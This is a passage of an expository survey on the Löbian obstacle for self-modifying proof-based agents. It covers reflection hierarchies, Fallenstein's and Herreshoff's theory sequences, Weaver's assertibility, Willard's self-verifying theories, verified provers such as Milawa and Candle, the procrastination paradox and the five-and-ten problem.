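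One could give every successor a checker of this kind and let each successor use further helpers in the same way. This works as long as the original agent remains to check and act. It does not cover a successor that must act where the first agent can't be consulted, or one that replaces the first agent altogether, because the first agent must then decide before the proofs exist. Replacing the checker is also an action, and its consequences depend on every proof the new checker will accept.

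#### A separate rule for building agents

The designer could also give up the naturalistic principle and use two rules. The agent writes a pair only after it proves that the pair is correct. It builds a successor only after it proves that the successor will act only on proofs in T and will place the same restrictions on anything it builds. A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a LessWrong post summarizing the draft, proposed nearly the same rule.

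The rule for building requires T to prove only facts about the successor's code, such as that it contains a proof checker for T. T does not have to prove that the successor's conclusions are true, so Löb's theorem does not prevent the proof. If T is sound, every agent in the series writes only correct pairs. The designer can see this from outside, although the agents cannot prove it. The reader who proposed the rule pointed out that it would never let the agents improve their basic logic.

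A more serious problem is that the designer has to fix the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world in advance. Suppose that building the helper uses so much power that one of the registers resets, which costs $1000. The helper still acts only on proofs, so the rule for building permits building it. The designer can add a condition about side effects, but the agent must then separate the side effects of building the helper from the effects of the helper's later actions, and apply ordinary proof only to the side effects.

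The rule also needs a definition of "successor". The agent might install a faster memory chip, connect a proof searcher to a device that writes whatever the searcher prints, or hire a person to work the registers. Each of these affects which numbers end up in the registers, and the designer has to decide beforehand which count as building an agent. A designer might accept this for a system that never rewrites its outer layer while everything inside that layer improves. Such a system could still become very capable and might be easier to prove things about, but it would not show how an agent could approve changes to the outer layer.

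#### Trust that lies outside the theory

Some people think the obstacle comes from a bad definition of trust. An agent that acts on proofs in T already relies on T being sound, even though it can't prove this. That reliance is part of how the agent applies theorems to the world, which happens outside T, so the agent has as much reason to rely on the helper's proofs as on its own. Proponents of this view also argue that since people trust their own logical reasoning, any definition that stops an agent from trusting itself must be wrong.

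This is correct for a proof the agent has already received. But the agent has to decide whether to build the helper before it receives any proofs, and its rule permits only actions that T proves good. Reliance outside T adds no theorems to T, so it does not change the decision. Similarly, a chess program follows the rules in its code without any theorem stating that they are the right rules.

The designer could add an axiom to the agent's theory, T, stating that T is sound. The agent could then approve a helper that uses T, but not one that also has the new axiom. Alternatively, both agents could have the axiom but act only on proofs in T. The first agent could then prove that the helper was safe, but it would not be allowed to act on the proof, because the proof would use the axiom.

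The practical question at the registers is whether the first agent will hand over the job. If it refuses to hand the job to a copy of itself, it has a defect that redefining "trust" does not fix.

The objection does show how narrow the result is. An agent can rely on reasoning that it cannot prove sound, and Löb's theorem prevents this only if the agent's rule for acting demands a proof. One might conclude that some other decision process, perhaps a learned one, should use formal logic as a tool and determine when to rely on a proof. Whether that process could approve a copy of itself would be a separate question, and PA is of little help in answering it.

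#### Assuming one's own consistency

Readers of LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* suggested, more specifically, that the agent could act on a conditional proof. It can't prove that its successor's decisions are reliable, but it may be able to prove that they are reliable if its own are. Whether this works depends on how much of the agent's reasoning is covered by the assumption that its own decisions are reliable.

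Suppose the agent assumes that all of its reasoning is consistent, including any reasoning that uses this assumption. Its theory S then contains T and an axiom stating that S itself is consistent. By Löb's theorem, S is inconsistent, even if T is consistent. This also follows from the second incompleteness theorem, because S proves its own consistency.

Suppose instead that the assumption concerns only T. The agent takes an action if T proves "if T is consistent, this action achieves the goal". If T is sound, this rule leads to no contradiction. But it amounts to acting on proofs in T plus the axiom that T is consistent, and a helper with the same rule uses the same enlarged theory. To approve the helper, the first agent would have to prove the enlarged theory consistent, and that theory cannot prove its own consistency. The agent can approve a helper that uses T alone, but that is again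 a step down the hierarchy.

One reader proposed assuming the consistency of an idealised version of the agent with unlimited computing power. This changes nothing, because a theory's consistency depends on its axioms and rules, not on how fast anyone can search for proofs.

#### Weaker principles of knowledge and belief

The proof of Löb's theorem uses only a few general principles about □. Many logics of knowledge and belief have the same principles, so the theorem causes trouble there too. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four conditions that are enough to derive it when □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes":

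- The language contains self-referential sentences of the kind that the diagonal lemma supplies.
- If the agent knows φ → ψ and knows φ, it knows ψ.
- The agent knows every theorem of the logic.
- If the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ. This principle is called positive introspection.

For provability, the last three are D2, D1 and D3. A contradiction follows once a logic also requires knowledge to be true or beliefs to be consistent. Ahrenbach says such a logic "crashes" and argues that the most popular ones do. These include S5 (the usual logic of knowledge), S4 (which Jaakko Hintikka preferred for knowledge), KD45 (the usual logic of belief), and the combined system of Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann. Some of these logics have negative introspection, the principle that an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not.

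| Logic | Subject | Source of positive introspection | Principle that leads to the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | Knowledge | Follows from truth and negative introspection | Knowledge is true |
| S4 | Knowledge | An axiom | Knowledge is true |
| Kraus and Lehmann | Knowledge and belief | Follows from other axioms, for both | Knowledge is true, and beliefs are consistent |
| KD45 | Belief | An axiom | Beliefs are consistent |

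Logicians can save these systems by leaving self-referential sentences out of the language. Ahrenbach objects that people understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", so a logic of human reasoning should be able to express them. Game theorists also use the idea of common knowledge, which is defined in terms of itself. A fact is common knowledge if it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge.

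One could instead stop requiring knowledge to be true. The agent would then be what the logician Raymond Smullyan called a modest reasoner, which is confident of being right only about the things it actually believes. PA is modest in this sense, because it proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ. Ahrenbach does not do this, since an agent could then know something false. He replaces both positive and negative introspection with a weaker condition on belief. In the stronger of his two logics, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ, while in the weaker one it does not know that it fails to know φ.

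A model with two worlds, w and v, shows that Löb's theorem fails for belief in these logics. Let the agent consider only v possible at both worlds, and let p be false at v. At v, the agent then does not believe p, so "if the agent believes p, then p" is true there. At w, the agent therefore believes this conditional. Löb's theorem would require the agent to believe p at w as well, but it does not, because p is false at v. The finite trees for GL exclude such models, because no world in a tree is above itself.

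Ahrenbach's logics are less safe than their name suggests, because Löb's theorem is only one way in which self-reference leads to contradiction. Write K for "the agent knows", and let D be a sentence for which D ↔ ¬KD is a theorem. Both logics keep the axiom that knowledge is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. That is enough for the following:

1. KD → D (knowledge is true)
2. KD → ¬KD (line 1 and D ↔ ¬KD)
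3. ¬KD (line 2)
4. D (line 3 and D ↔ ¬KD)
5. KD (line 4, because the agent knows every theorem)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, and no step uses positive introspection. The derivation is a version of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Ahrenbach proves that his logics are sound, but the proof applies to a language without sentences like D. The derivation does not work for belief because belief has no truth axiom, so his treatment of belief is more promising than his treatment of knowledge.

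Positive introspection holds for a proof-based agent because its beliefs are the theorems of T, and any theory containing PA can prove D3. A designer could avoid D3 only by choosing a theory too weak to be of much use to the agent. For people, positive introspection is easy to doubt, since someone can believe a thing without being aware of believing it.

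## Theories and theorem provers that regain part of self-trust

A chain of successors that moves down a hierarchy of theories has to end. One way to avoid this is to use an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each with a reflection principle for the next. An agent that uses T₀ could then approve a successor that uses T₁, which could approve one that uses T₂, and so on without end.

### An endless sequence of theories

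The simplest version defines Tₙ as PA plus uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁. This definition is circular, since T₀ refers to T₁, which refers to T₂, and so on, but the circularity is not a problem in itself. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein, from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies the definition.

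Unfortunately, all the theories in that sequence are inconsistent. Let E be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent".

1. Suppose PA proves E.
2. Each Tₙ contains PA, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is one case of reflection. So Tₙ is inconsistent.
4. This holds for every n, so E is true.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □E → E. By Löb's theorem it proves E, and since PA is sound, E is true.

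Herreshoff avoided this by adding a condition. In his sequence, Tₙ is PA plus the following axiom for each formula φ(x):

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove the condition for any particular n by calculation, so each Tₙ proves reflection for Tₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove the condition for all n, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. PA therefore cannot carry out step 3 for every n, and the argument above fails.

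The proof that these theories are consistent takes place in ZFC. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a ZFC proof of a contradiction. The condition in Tₙ is then false, so Tₙ adds nothing to PA. Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA plus uniform reflection for PA, Tₙ₋₂ adds uniform reflection for that theory, and so on down to T₀, which is equivalent to PA with n rounds of reflection added. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

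Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this, since the proof of the contradiction can be checked in ZFC, and would then prove its own consistency. ZFC can't do that if it is consistent, so T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The other theories are then consistent too, since an inconsistency in Tₙ₊₁ would make Tₙ inconsistent.

An agent that uses T₀ can approve a successor for any goal the theory can express, and the series never ends. But every Tₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let E now be the sentence "every Tₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves E. Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves ZFC inconsistent. If n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then ZFC is inconsistent. If it does not, reflection applies and gives the same conclusion. Tₙ therefore proves ZFC inconsistent in both cases, so PA proves □E → E, and Löb's theorem gives E.

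Suppose a machine charges $1000 to start a search through all proofs in ZFC, and pays back $1020 if it finds a contradiction. An agent that uses T₀ proves that it will gain $20, so it pays. If ZFC is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the search never ends and the agent loses its $1000.

The logician Albert Visser used the same technique to build a descending sequence, and *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) adapts his proof to a base theory weaker than PA. The paper also reports a theorem by Pakhomov and Walsh that rules out a version without the drawback. A sentence is Σ₂ if it has the form "there is a number x such that for every number y …", where a finite calculation can check the rest. For theories with a modest amount of induction, no program can list an endless sequence in which no theory has a false Σ₂ theorem and each proves that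 the next has none. Such sequences do exist if the condition covers only false Σ₁ theorems.

Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem does not cover sequences of theories that no program can list. Łełyk and Walsh find that some of these exist and others don't, depending on how one describes the sequence in arithmetic. Such sequences are of little use to designers, because a machine could not work out which theory comes next.

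### Trusting the next theory to be consistent

An agent that needs less trust can avoid false theorems altogether. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a construction that he and Paul Christiano worked out at the December 2013 workshop. It keeps Herreshoff's condition but replaces reflection with consistency. Tₙ is PA plus a single axiom:

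if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The same argument shows that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. They are then also sound, because Tₙ adds only one axiom to PA, the true statement that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Consistency is equivalent to reflection for Π₁ sentences, which are claims that a single counterexample would refute. An agent that uses Tₙ can therefore trust its successor's proofs of such claims. They include claims about the registers and goals of the form "X never happens", provided a finite calculation can show whether X has happened by a given time. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", in a world that a computer could simulate.

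It does not cover the machine that pays $20 for each number whose Goodstein sequence ends, because "this sequence reaches 0" is a Σ₁ claim.

The theories also get weaker along the sequence, since Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves and also that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But the loss is limited if we measure a theory's strength as logicians do, by an ordinal that is roughly the length of the transfinite inductions it can justify. These ordinals can't increase along the sequence, and they can't decrease forever, so from some point on they are all the same.

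### An unknown number of steps

Fallenstein also found a way for every agent in the series to use one and the same theory. The 2013 draft includes it under the name "parametric polymorphism", a term from programming for code that works for any value of some parameter. The theory, here called P, is PA with an extra constant κ, which stands for an unspecified number. For each formula φ(x, κ), P has the axiom

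if κ > 0, then for every x, □φ(x, κ) → φ(x, κ − 1),

where □ means "P proves". So whatever P proves about κ is true of the number one below it.

An induction on κ shows that the axioms are true whichever ordinary number κ stands for:

1. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so each axiom of this form is true.
2. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. The theorems of P are then also true when κ is n. So if P proves φ(x, κ), φ(x, n) is true.
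3. When κ is n + 1, φ(x, n) is exactly what the axiom infers from □φ(x, κ), so the axiom is true.

For a sentence φ that does not mention κ, P proves only that if κ > 0, then □φ → φ. This is compatible with Löb's theorem because P cannot prove κ > 0. If a designer added κ > 0 to the theory and updated □ to match, the new theory would prove ¬□⊥ and would therefore be inconsistent.

Now suppose the machine announces a new sum and product every minute, and any wrong pair costs $1000. Each agent works for one minute and then hands over to a successor. It takes an action only if P proves that the action will lead to no wrong pair for κ minutes. An agent can approve a successor with the same theory and the same rule:

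1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove, since no minutes are involved.
2. If κ > 0, the successor acts only when P proves that its action leads to no wrong pair for κ minutes after the handover.
3. By the axiom, there will be no wrong pair for κ − 1 minutes after the handover.
4. The first agent can check its own minute directly, which makes κ minutes in total.

P therefore proves that building the successor is safe for κ minutes. Since P's theorems are true for every value of κ, no agent in the series writes a wrong pair.

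The agents cannot draw this last conclusion. P does not prove that κ is greater than 0, so an agent that uses P cannot prove that its successor will get through even one minute without a mistake. The designer has to reason outside P to see that a theorem about κ holds when κ is replaced by any number. The method also requires a goal that can be divided into steps, so that safety in the first minute and safety for κ − 1 minutes after the handover add up to safety for κ minutes.

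### Agents with a fallback

The agents described so far either achieve a goal or do nothing. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) extends the approach to agents that compare expected utilities. Such an agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for each observation, and a suggester, which can be any program. The designer need not trust the suggester. It may propose another action together with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least that of the default. If a checker verifies the proof, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the default.

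Suppose the proposed action is to install a new agent of the same kind, whose proofs are in a theory T′. T proves that this is at least as good as the default if it can prove three things:

- The action really will leave the new agent in charge.
- The new agent's fallback policy is at least as good as the old default.
- Whatever T′ proves is true, in the form of uniform reflection.

The new agent will take either its own default action or one that T′ proves is at least as good. By reflection, its action is at least as good as its default in both cases. By averaging over the new agent's possible observations, T proves that the new agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, and hence at least as well as the old default.

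The third condition requires one of the sequences above. Fallenstein and Soares would like to use the sound one, but it has reflection only for Π₁ sentences, and a comparison of expected utilities over an unlimited future does not look like one. They rewrite the comparison to make it one. Let the utility at each time lie between 0 and 1, and let later times count for less, so that the weights have a finite sum. The new action is then at least as good as the default exactly when, for every pair of times t and t′,

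(utility of the new action up to t) + (all the weight remaining after t) ≥ (utility of the default up to t′).

The left side is the most the new action could still achieve, and the right side is the least the default is certain to achieve. If the weights, their sum and the utilities are computable fractions, a calculation can check each case, so the whole claim is Π₁.

Their theorem does not carry over to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which adopts a rewrite only if it can prove the rewrite strictly better than keeping its present software. If the machine's theory were inconsistent, the present software might find a faulty proof that happens to recommend the best possible policy, which no rewrite would beat. The machine cannot rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

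The first condition is also demanding, because installing software can fail. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) translates the theorem into causal graphs, which represent the world as variables with arrows from causes to effects. The agent is one variable and its successor is another that it can set. He then allows the installation to fail, for instance because of cosmic rays or another agent's interference. The agent now has to prove that installing the successor is worthwhile on average, counting the failures. If the installation works 99 per cent of the time, the new fallback is worth 10, and a failure is worth 0, the average is 9.9, which is enough if the old default is worth 9.

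Soares gives the example of Botworld, a simulated grid of robots that can build and reprogram one another, where a parent could prove the conditions about its environment. But his theorem still assumes reflection for the successor's theory, so it does not reduce how much trust an agent needs.

### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust in successors also causes trouble. Suppose an agent's goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when, and each minute the agent can press it or wait. Fallenstein and Soares describe how the agent might conclude that waiting is safe. Next minute it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so the button gets pressed either way. The agent therefore waits, but the same reasoning applies every minute, so nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky described this problem, called the procrastination paradox,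 in a 2013 report.

This result follows directly from the theorem about fallback policies. If pressing is the default and is worth 1, waiting leaves the same agent in charge with the same default, so by the theorem waiting is at least as good as pressing. If the agent's theory has full reflection for itself and its suggester always proposes waiting, the agent will therefore wait forever. Such a theory is inconsistent anyway, but Herreshoff's consistent theories have the same problem.

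Suppose the agent in minute n uses Tₙ and waits only if Tₙ proves that somebody will press the button later. Tₙ proves that the next agent will either press the button or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that somebody will press it after that. By reflection, Tₙ therefore proves that somebody will press it. So every agent has a proof that justifies waiting. If each searches long enough to find it, nobody ever presses the button and all these theorems are false, though they hold in the nonstandard models of these theories, where somebody presses the button after a nonstandard number of minutes.

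The paradox also affects, in almost the same form, a system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs. An agent that uses plain PA or ZFC presses the button, because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from justifying the wait. Fallenstein's sound theories also avoid the paradox, because they have reflection only for Π₁ claims and "somebody will press the button" is a Σ₁ claim. An agent that uses P presses the button too, because to justify waiting it would have to prove that waiting works even if κ is 0, when the axioms give it no trust in its successor.

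A deadline removes the difficulty. If somebody must press the button within an hour, the agent in the last minute can't prove that someone will press it later, unless its theory is inconsistent. Without a deadline, a design that overcomes the Löbian obstacle must give its agents some other reason to stop waiting.

### Acting on what is assertible

The sequences above change the axioms about proof. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, leaves provability alone and adds a new predicate. Wφ means that φ is assertible, in other words that there is a perfect justification, or warrant, for asserting it. W applies to all sentences, including those that contain W. The main axioms are:

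- φ → Wφ, which Weaver calls capture.
- W(φ → ψ) → (Wφ → Wψ).
- W(φ and ψ) holds exactly when Wφ and Wψ both hold, and similarly for "or".
- W(∀n φ(n)) holds exactly when Wφ(n) holds for every n.

Two familiar principles are missing: the axiom Wφ → φ and, for sentences that contain W, the law of excluded middle (either φ or ¬φ).

These omissions keep self-reference from causing a contradiction. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬WL. If L holds, then WL follows by capture and ¬WL follows from the equivalence, so L is false. With the axiom WL → L, we could infer ¬WL from ¬L, and since ¬WL is equivalent to L, this would be a contradiction. Without that axiom, the argument stops at ¬L.

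Weaver starts with any theory S that extends PA and adds the axioms for W, induction for formulas that contain W, and a further axiom stating that all these axioms are assertible. The resulting theory proves that everything it proves is assertible. The argument is by induction on the lines of a proof, using the facts that the axioms are assertible and that modus ponens preserves assertibility.

The theory also proves that its own consistency is assertible. For each number n, it proves that it can prove "n does not code a proof of a contradiction", by the trick Heck used against Artemov. So each of these sentences is assertible, and by the axiom for ∀, so is the general statement. This would contradict Gödel's theorem only if the theory could infer φ from Wφ.

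To show that the system is safe, Weaver labels sentences false in stages. At stage 0, false equations get the label, and no sentence of the form Wφ does. At each later stage, Wφ gets the label if φ had it one stage earlier. No axiom ever gets the label, and modus ponens never derives a sentence that gets it from sentences that never do. So if S is sound, the new system does not prove any false sentence φ of arithmetic, nor Wφ, nor WWφ, and so on.

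The designer can therefore allow the agent to act on Wφ whenever it may act on φ. If a helper reports that it has proved 2 and 6 correct, the agent infers that "2 and 6 are correct" is assertible and writes the pair without seeing the proof. Simply deleting "provable" from the agent's theorems would be dangerous, because PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves a contradiction. With both mentions of provability deleted, this theorem becomes "if PA is consistent, then a contradiction is true."

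Delegating the action is harder, because a successor with the same rule acts when it proves Wφ, and from this the first agent can infer only WWφ. Weaver introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, with axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, …. The first agent takes an action if it proves the statement that the action leads to the goal, with κ₁ W's in front of it. The second agent needs only κ₂ W's, one fewer, which makes up for the W added when the first agent reasons about the second's proof. All the agents use the same theory.

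No ordinary number can be κ₁, because the sequence would have to descend from it forever. But ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of the axioms, so all the axioms together are consistent, by the same argument that produced nonstandard models of PA. Weaver admits that this solution has a nonstandard flavour and doubts that a standard one exists. The solution is also vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. The proof requires only that the second agent will take some permitted action, and that action can be to build a third agent. If the goal is for somebody to press a button, every agent is permitted to pass the job on.

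### Theories that prove their own consistency

Another option is to weaken arithmetic until Gödel's second theorem no longer applies. Since the 1990s the logician Dan Willard has constructed theories with an axiom stating that the theory, including the axiom itself, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent. Willard's theories avoid this because they don't prove that certain basic operations always have a result.

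His idea depends on how quickly a proof can reach large numbers. Starting from 2, n doublings reach about 2ⁿ, while n squarings reach 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The code of a proof with n steps is larger than 2ⁿ but can be much smaller than 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Suppose a theory proves that sums always exist but doesn't prove that products do, and consider the smallest proof of a contradiction in it. All the numbers this proof constructs are smaller than its own code. Among numbers that small, the consistency axiom is true because no smaller proof of a contradiction exists. The other axioms are also true, so the proof derives a contradiction from true premises, which is impossible. If the theory proved that products always exist, the proof could construct numbers larger than its own code, and the argument would fail.

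This works for semantic tableaux, a restricted style of proof that cannot use lemmas as shortcuts. For ordinary proofs with modus ponens, Willard also has to give up proving that every number has a successor. The resulting theories can still prove versions of all the Π₁ theorems of PA, because a Π₁ sentence makes a claim about the numbers there are and does not require larger ones to exist.

The agent at the registers could then prove its own consistency, but it might not be able to use that theorem. To conclude that its helper will never write a wrong pair, the agent has to argue that if the helper proved a wrong pair correct, there would also be a proof that the pair is wrong, and the two proofs would combine into a proof of a contradiction. The refutation and the combined proof may have very large codes, and the theory does not in general prove that such large numbers exist.

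### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) keeps ordinary arithmetic but changes what the agent requires of its successors. It considers bots that answer two kinds of question, whether they would like some chocolate and whether they accept a given bot as a successor. Every bot in any chain of successors should accept the chocolate.

The obvious design calls a bot good if every bot in every chain that starts with it accepts the chocolate. It accepts the chocolate, and it accepts a successor when T proves that successor good. To accept itself, the bot needs a proof that every bot Y with a proof of being good is good:

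□good(Y) → good(Y).

When Y refuses chocolate, T proves that Y is not good, so by Löb's theorem a consistent T cannot prove this.

Payor then changes the definition so that a bot is good if it accepts the chocolate and T proves that each successor it accepts is good. "Good" occurs in its own definition, but only inside "T proves", so the diagonal lemma supplies a formula for it. There might be many such formulas, but Löb's theorem makes them all provably equivalent. A reader who had objected that bots with different formulas might not trust each other withdrew the objection for this reason.

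The new bot accepts a successor when T proves it good in the new sense. To accept itself, it needs only

□good(Y) → □good(Y),

which is trivially true. If T is sound, a designer can follow any chain of successors and conclude that each bot accepts the chocolate. The new bot also accepts every successor that the old one did, and accepts the old bot itself.

The bot still has no general trust in its own theory. It rejects a successor that accepts Y when it finds a proof that good(Y) is provable, because to approve that successor the bot would have to prove □□good(Y) → □good(Y). Payor describes the change as brittle and specific to this problem, and credits the idea to a LessWrong user called Giles, who had it 13 years earlier.

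A further difficulty arises if the goal is to get something done rather than to avoid a mistake. Suppose a bot counts as good if it presses a button or builds a successor that T proves good. Let X be a bot that never presses the button and always builds a copy of itself. Then good(X) is equivalent to □good(X), which makes it a Henkin sentence. By Löb's theorem, T proves that X is good, even though X postpones the task forever.

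### Milawa

Programmers have built theorem provers that can replace their own proof checkers. Jared Davis designed Milawa for his doctoral thesis, completed in 2009. It starts with a small checker that accepts only long proofs made of very simple steps. To install a new checker, the user must give the current one a proof of this claim:

for every p and φ, if the new checker accepts p as a proof of φ, then φ has a proof in the original system.

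A new checker for PA could accept any correct sum in a single line after calculating it. The original proof of 6 + 2 = 8 took five lines, and a proof of this kind for m + n takes 2n + 1 lines. To install the new checker, one proves by induction on n that these lines always exist and form a valid proof. This has to be done only once, and from then on the prover can confirm the value of 6 + 1,000,000 with one calculation, where the original checker would need 2,000,001 lines. Nobody has to write those lines out, because the theorem guarantees that they exist.

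Löb's theorem does not block this, because the claim concerns provability and not truth. If □ means "provable in the original system", the user has to prove

(the new checker accepts a proof of φ) → □φ,

whereas Löb's theorem restricts proofs of □φ → φ. An identical copy of the original checker satisfies the condition trivially, just as Payor's bot accepts itself. Users can also repeat the process without limit. A third checker again has to accept only what the original system proves, and the second checker can verify the proof of this. Milawa acquires its more advanced methods through a series of such replacements, and no replacement makes the logic any weaker.

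Replacing the checker also doesn't make the system stronger. Every theorem that the last checker accepts already had a proof in the original system, although that proof may be too long for any computer to store.

The condition also gives no protection against an unsound theory. For example, PA plus the axiom "PA proves a contradiction" proves that every sentence has a proof in that same extended theory. A prover based on this theory would therefore let the user install a checker that accepts any string as a proof of anything. Someone who installs a new checker in Milawa relies on the original system being sound, at least for claims about which proofs exist, and has to justify that soundness from outside the system.

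Applied to an agent, Milawa's condition is a case of the separate rule for building agents and, like that rule, it ignores side effects. Ignoring them does no harm in a program whose only output is theorems.

### Verifying a prover from a stronger theory

Davis and Magnus Myreen later used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's original system is sound, down to the machine code that runs it. HOL4 is a prover for higher-order logic (HOL), which can quantify over functions and sets as well as individual objects. Anyone who relies on this proof has to trust HOL4 instead of Milawa, and HOL4 is a larger system with a stronger logic.

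Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022, goes further. It is a verified version of HOL Light, another prover for higher-order logic. Their soundness proof, also in HOL4, covers the compiled program, so users need not trust the compiler. But Candle and HOL4 use essentially the same logic, which cannot prove its own soundness, so the proof needs an additional assumption about set theory.

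Fallenstein and Kumar used a similar assumption to give HOL4 a reflection principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work in 2015, Kumar had already shown that if higher-order logic contains a model of set theory, it also contains a model of higher-order logic. He and Fallenstein then showed that a simpler axiom gives the model of set theory. Whatever the logic proves holds in the model. For a suitable φ, HOL4 can also prove that φ means the same inside the model as outside, so it can infer φ from its provability.

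The enlarged theory does not have this principle for itself, and a further level of trust requires another assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore also worked on model polymorphism, in which proofs refer to an unspecified model of set theory, much as proofs in P refer to an unspecified number κ. MIRI said the pair's next goal was toy models of agents that reason this way.

Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a proof checker for the prover Lean, written in Lean itself. In 2024 Carneiro reported that it could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and took 20 to 50 per cent longer than the standard C++ checker. A second checker is useful because a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Carneiro also set out to prove in Lean that the program follows Lean's rules, but had not finished the proof at the time. Like Milawa's condition, this claim is about what the rules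 allow, and proving that everything they allow is true would again need axioms that Lean does not have.

The table compares the constructions and the provers.

| System | What an agent or user can trust | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's sequence | Everything the next theory proves | False theorems, including that ZFC is inconsistent, and endless postponement |
| Fallenstein's sound sequence | The next theory's Π₁ theorems | No trust in proofs that something will eventually happen, and slightly weaker successors |
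| The theory P with κ | The same theory's theorems about κ, applied to κ − 1 | Goals must divide into steps, and the agent proves safety only for κ of them |
| Weaver's assertibility | That everything the theory proves is assertible | No inference from "assertible" to "true", and nonstandard numbers for chains of agents |
| Willard's theories | The theory's own consistency | No proof that products always exist, or for ordinary proofs even successors |
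| Payor's bots | Successors that T proves good in the new sense | A weaker definition of "good", which only a designer who trusts T can link to the original goal |
| Milawa | New checkers that accept only what the original system proves | No new theorems, and reliance on the original system being sound |
| Candle | That the compiled prover accepts only sound proofs | Reliance on HOL4 and an assumption about set theory |
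| Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection | What higher-order logic proves, for suitable sentences | An extra axiom for each level of trust |
| Lean4Lean | Agreement between two separate checkers | A proof of correctness that was incomplete in 2024, and no proof that Lean's rules are sound |

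## Agents that prove theorems about their own choices

A proof-based agent can reason about its own present choice as well as about its successors, because its theory can describe its own program. Let A be the action that the program outputs and U the payoff. The agent searches PA for proofs of sentences of the form

A = a → U = u,

or "if I do a, I get u", and takes the action with the best result it has proved.

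A sentence with "→" is true whenever the part before the arrow is false, so for any action the agent does not take, "if I do this, I get u" is true for every u.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. The payoff is simply the note it takes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the agent this program. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form

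(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. If the search ends without one, it takes the $10.

One would expect no such proof to exist. But let ψ be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

PA can prove □ψ → ψ from the two programs:

1. Suppose PA proves ψ.
2. The agent then finds a proof with x greater than y, so it takes the $5.
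3. Since A = 5, the payoff is 5, and the first half of ψ is true.
4. Since A = 5, "A = 10" is false, and the second half of ψ is true as well.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves ψ. If the agent searches for long enough, it therefore finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Everything the agent has proved is true, including the claim that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, which is true only because the agent does not take the $10. A longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the proof, and a stronger theory doesn't help because Löb's theorem applies to it too.

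The program above takes the $5 only if it finds a proof, so it treats the two notes differently. An agent that treated them alike would accept any proof that gives a payoff for each note, then take the note with the higher payoff. If it looks at short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the payoff rule gives a very short proof of the correct payoffs. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they get hardly any longer when the payoff becomes harder to calculate. Demski and Garrabrant point out that replacing the payoff rule with a complicated program that has the same output will make the shortest proof a spurious one.

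The argument still applies if an agent is uncertain of its own action, as any real agent might be because hardware can fail. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this problem can go through the same argument on the assumption that it does. Hardware failure is also a bad guide to what an alternative would be like. Suppose an agent always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right then looks disastrous, because a damaged agent would make other mistakes too. If the agent goes left only for this reason, it has learned nothing about the right path itself.

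### Doing what one has proved one will not do

The usual repair is to add a rule that the agent applies before anything else. If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. This is often called the chicken rule. Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem has this rule and first looks for a proof of A ≠ 10.

1. Suppose PA proves ψ. It then proves A = 10 → U = 0.
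2. PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10, from the payoff rule.
3. PA therefore proves A ≠ 10.
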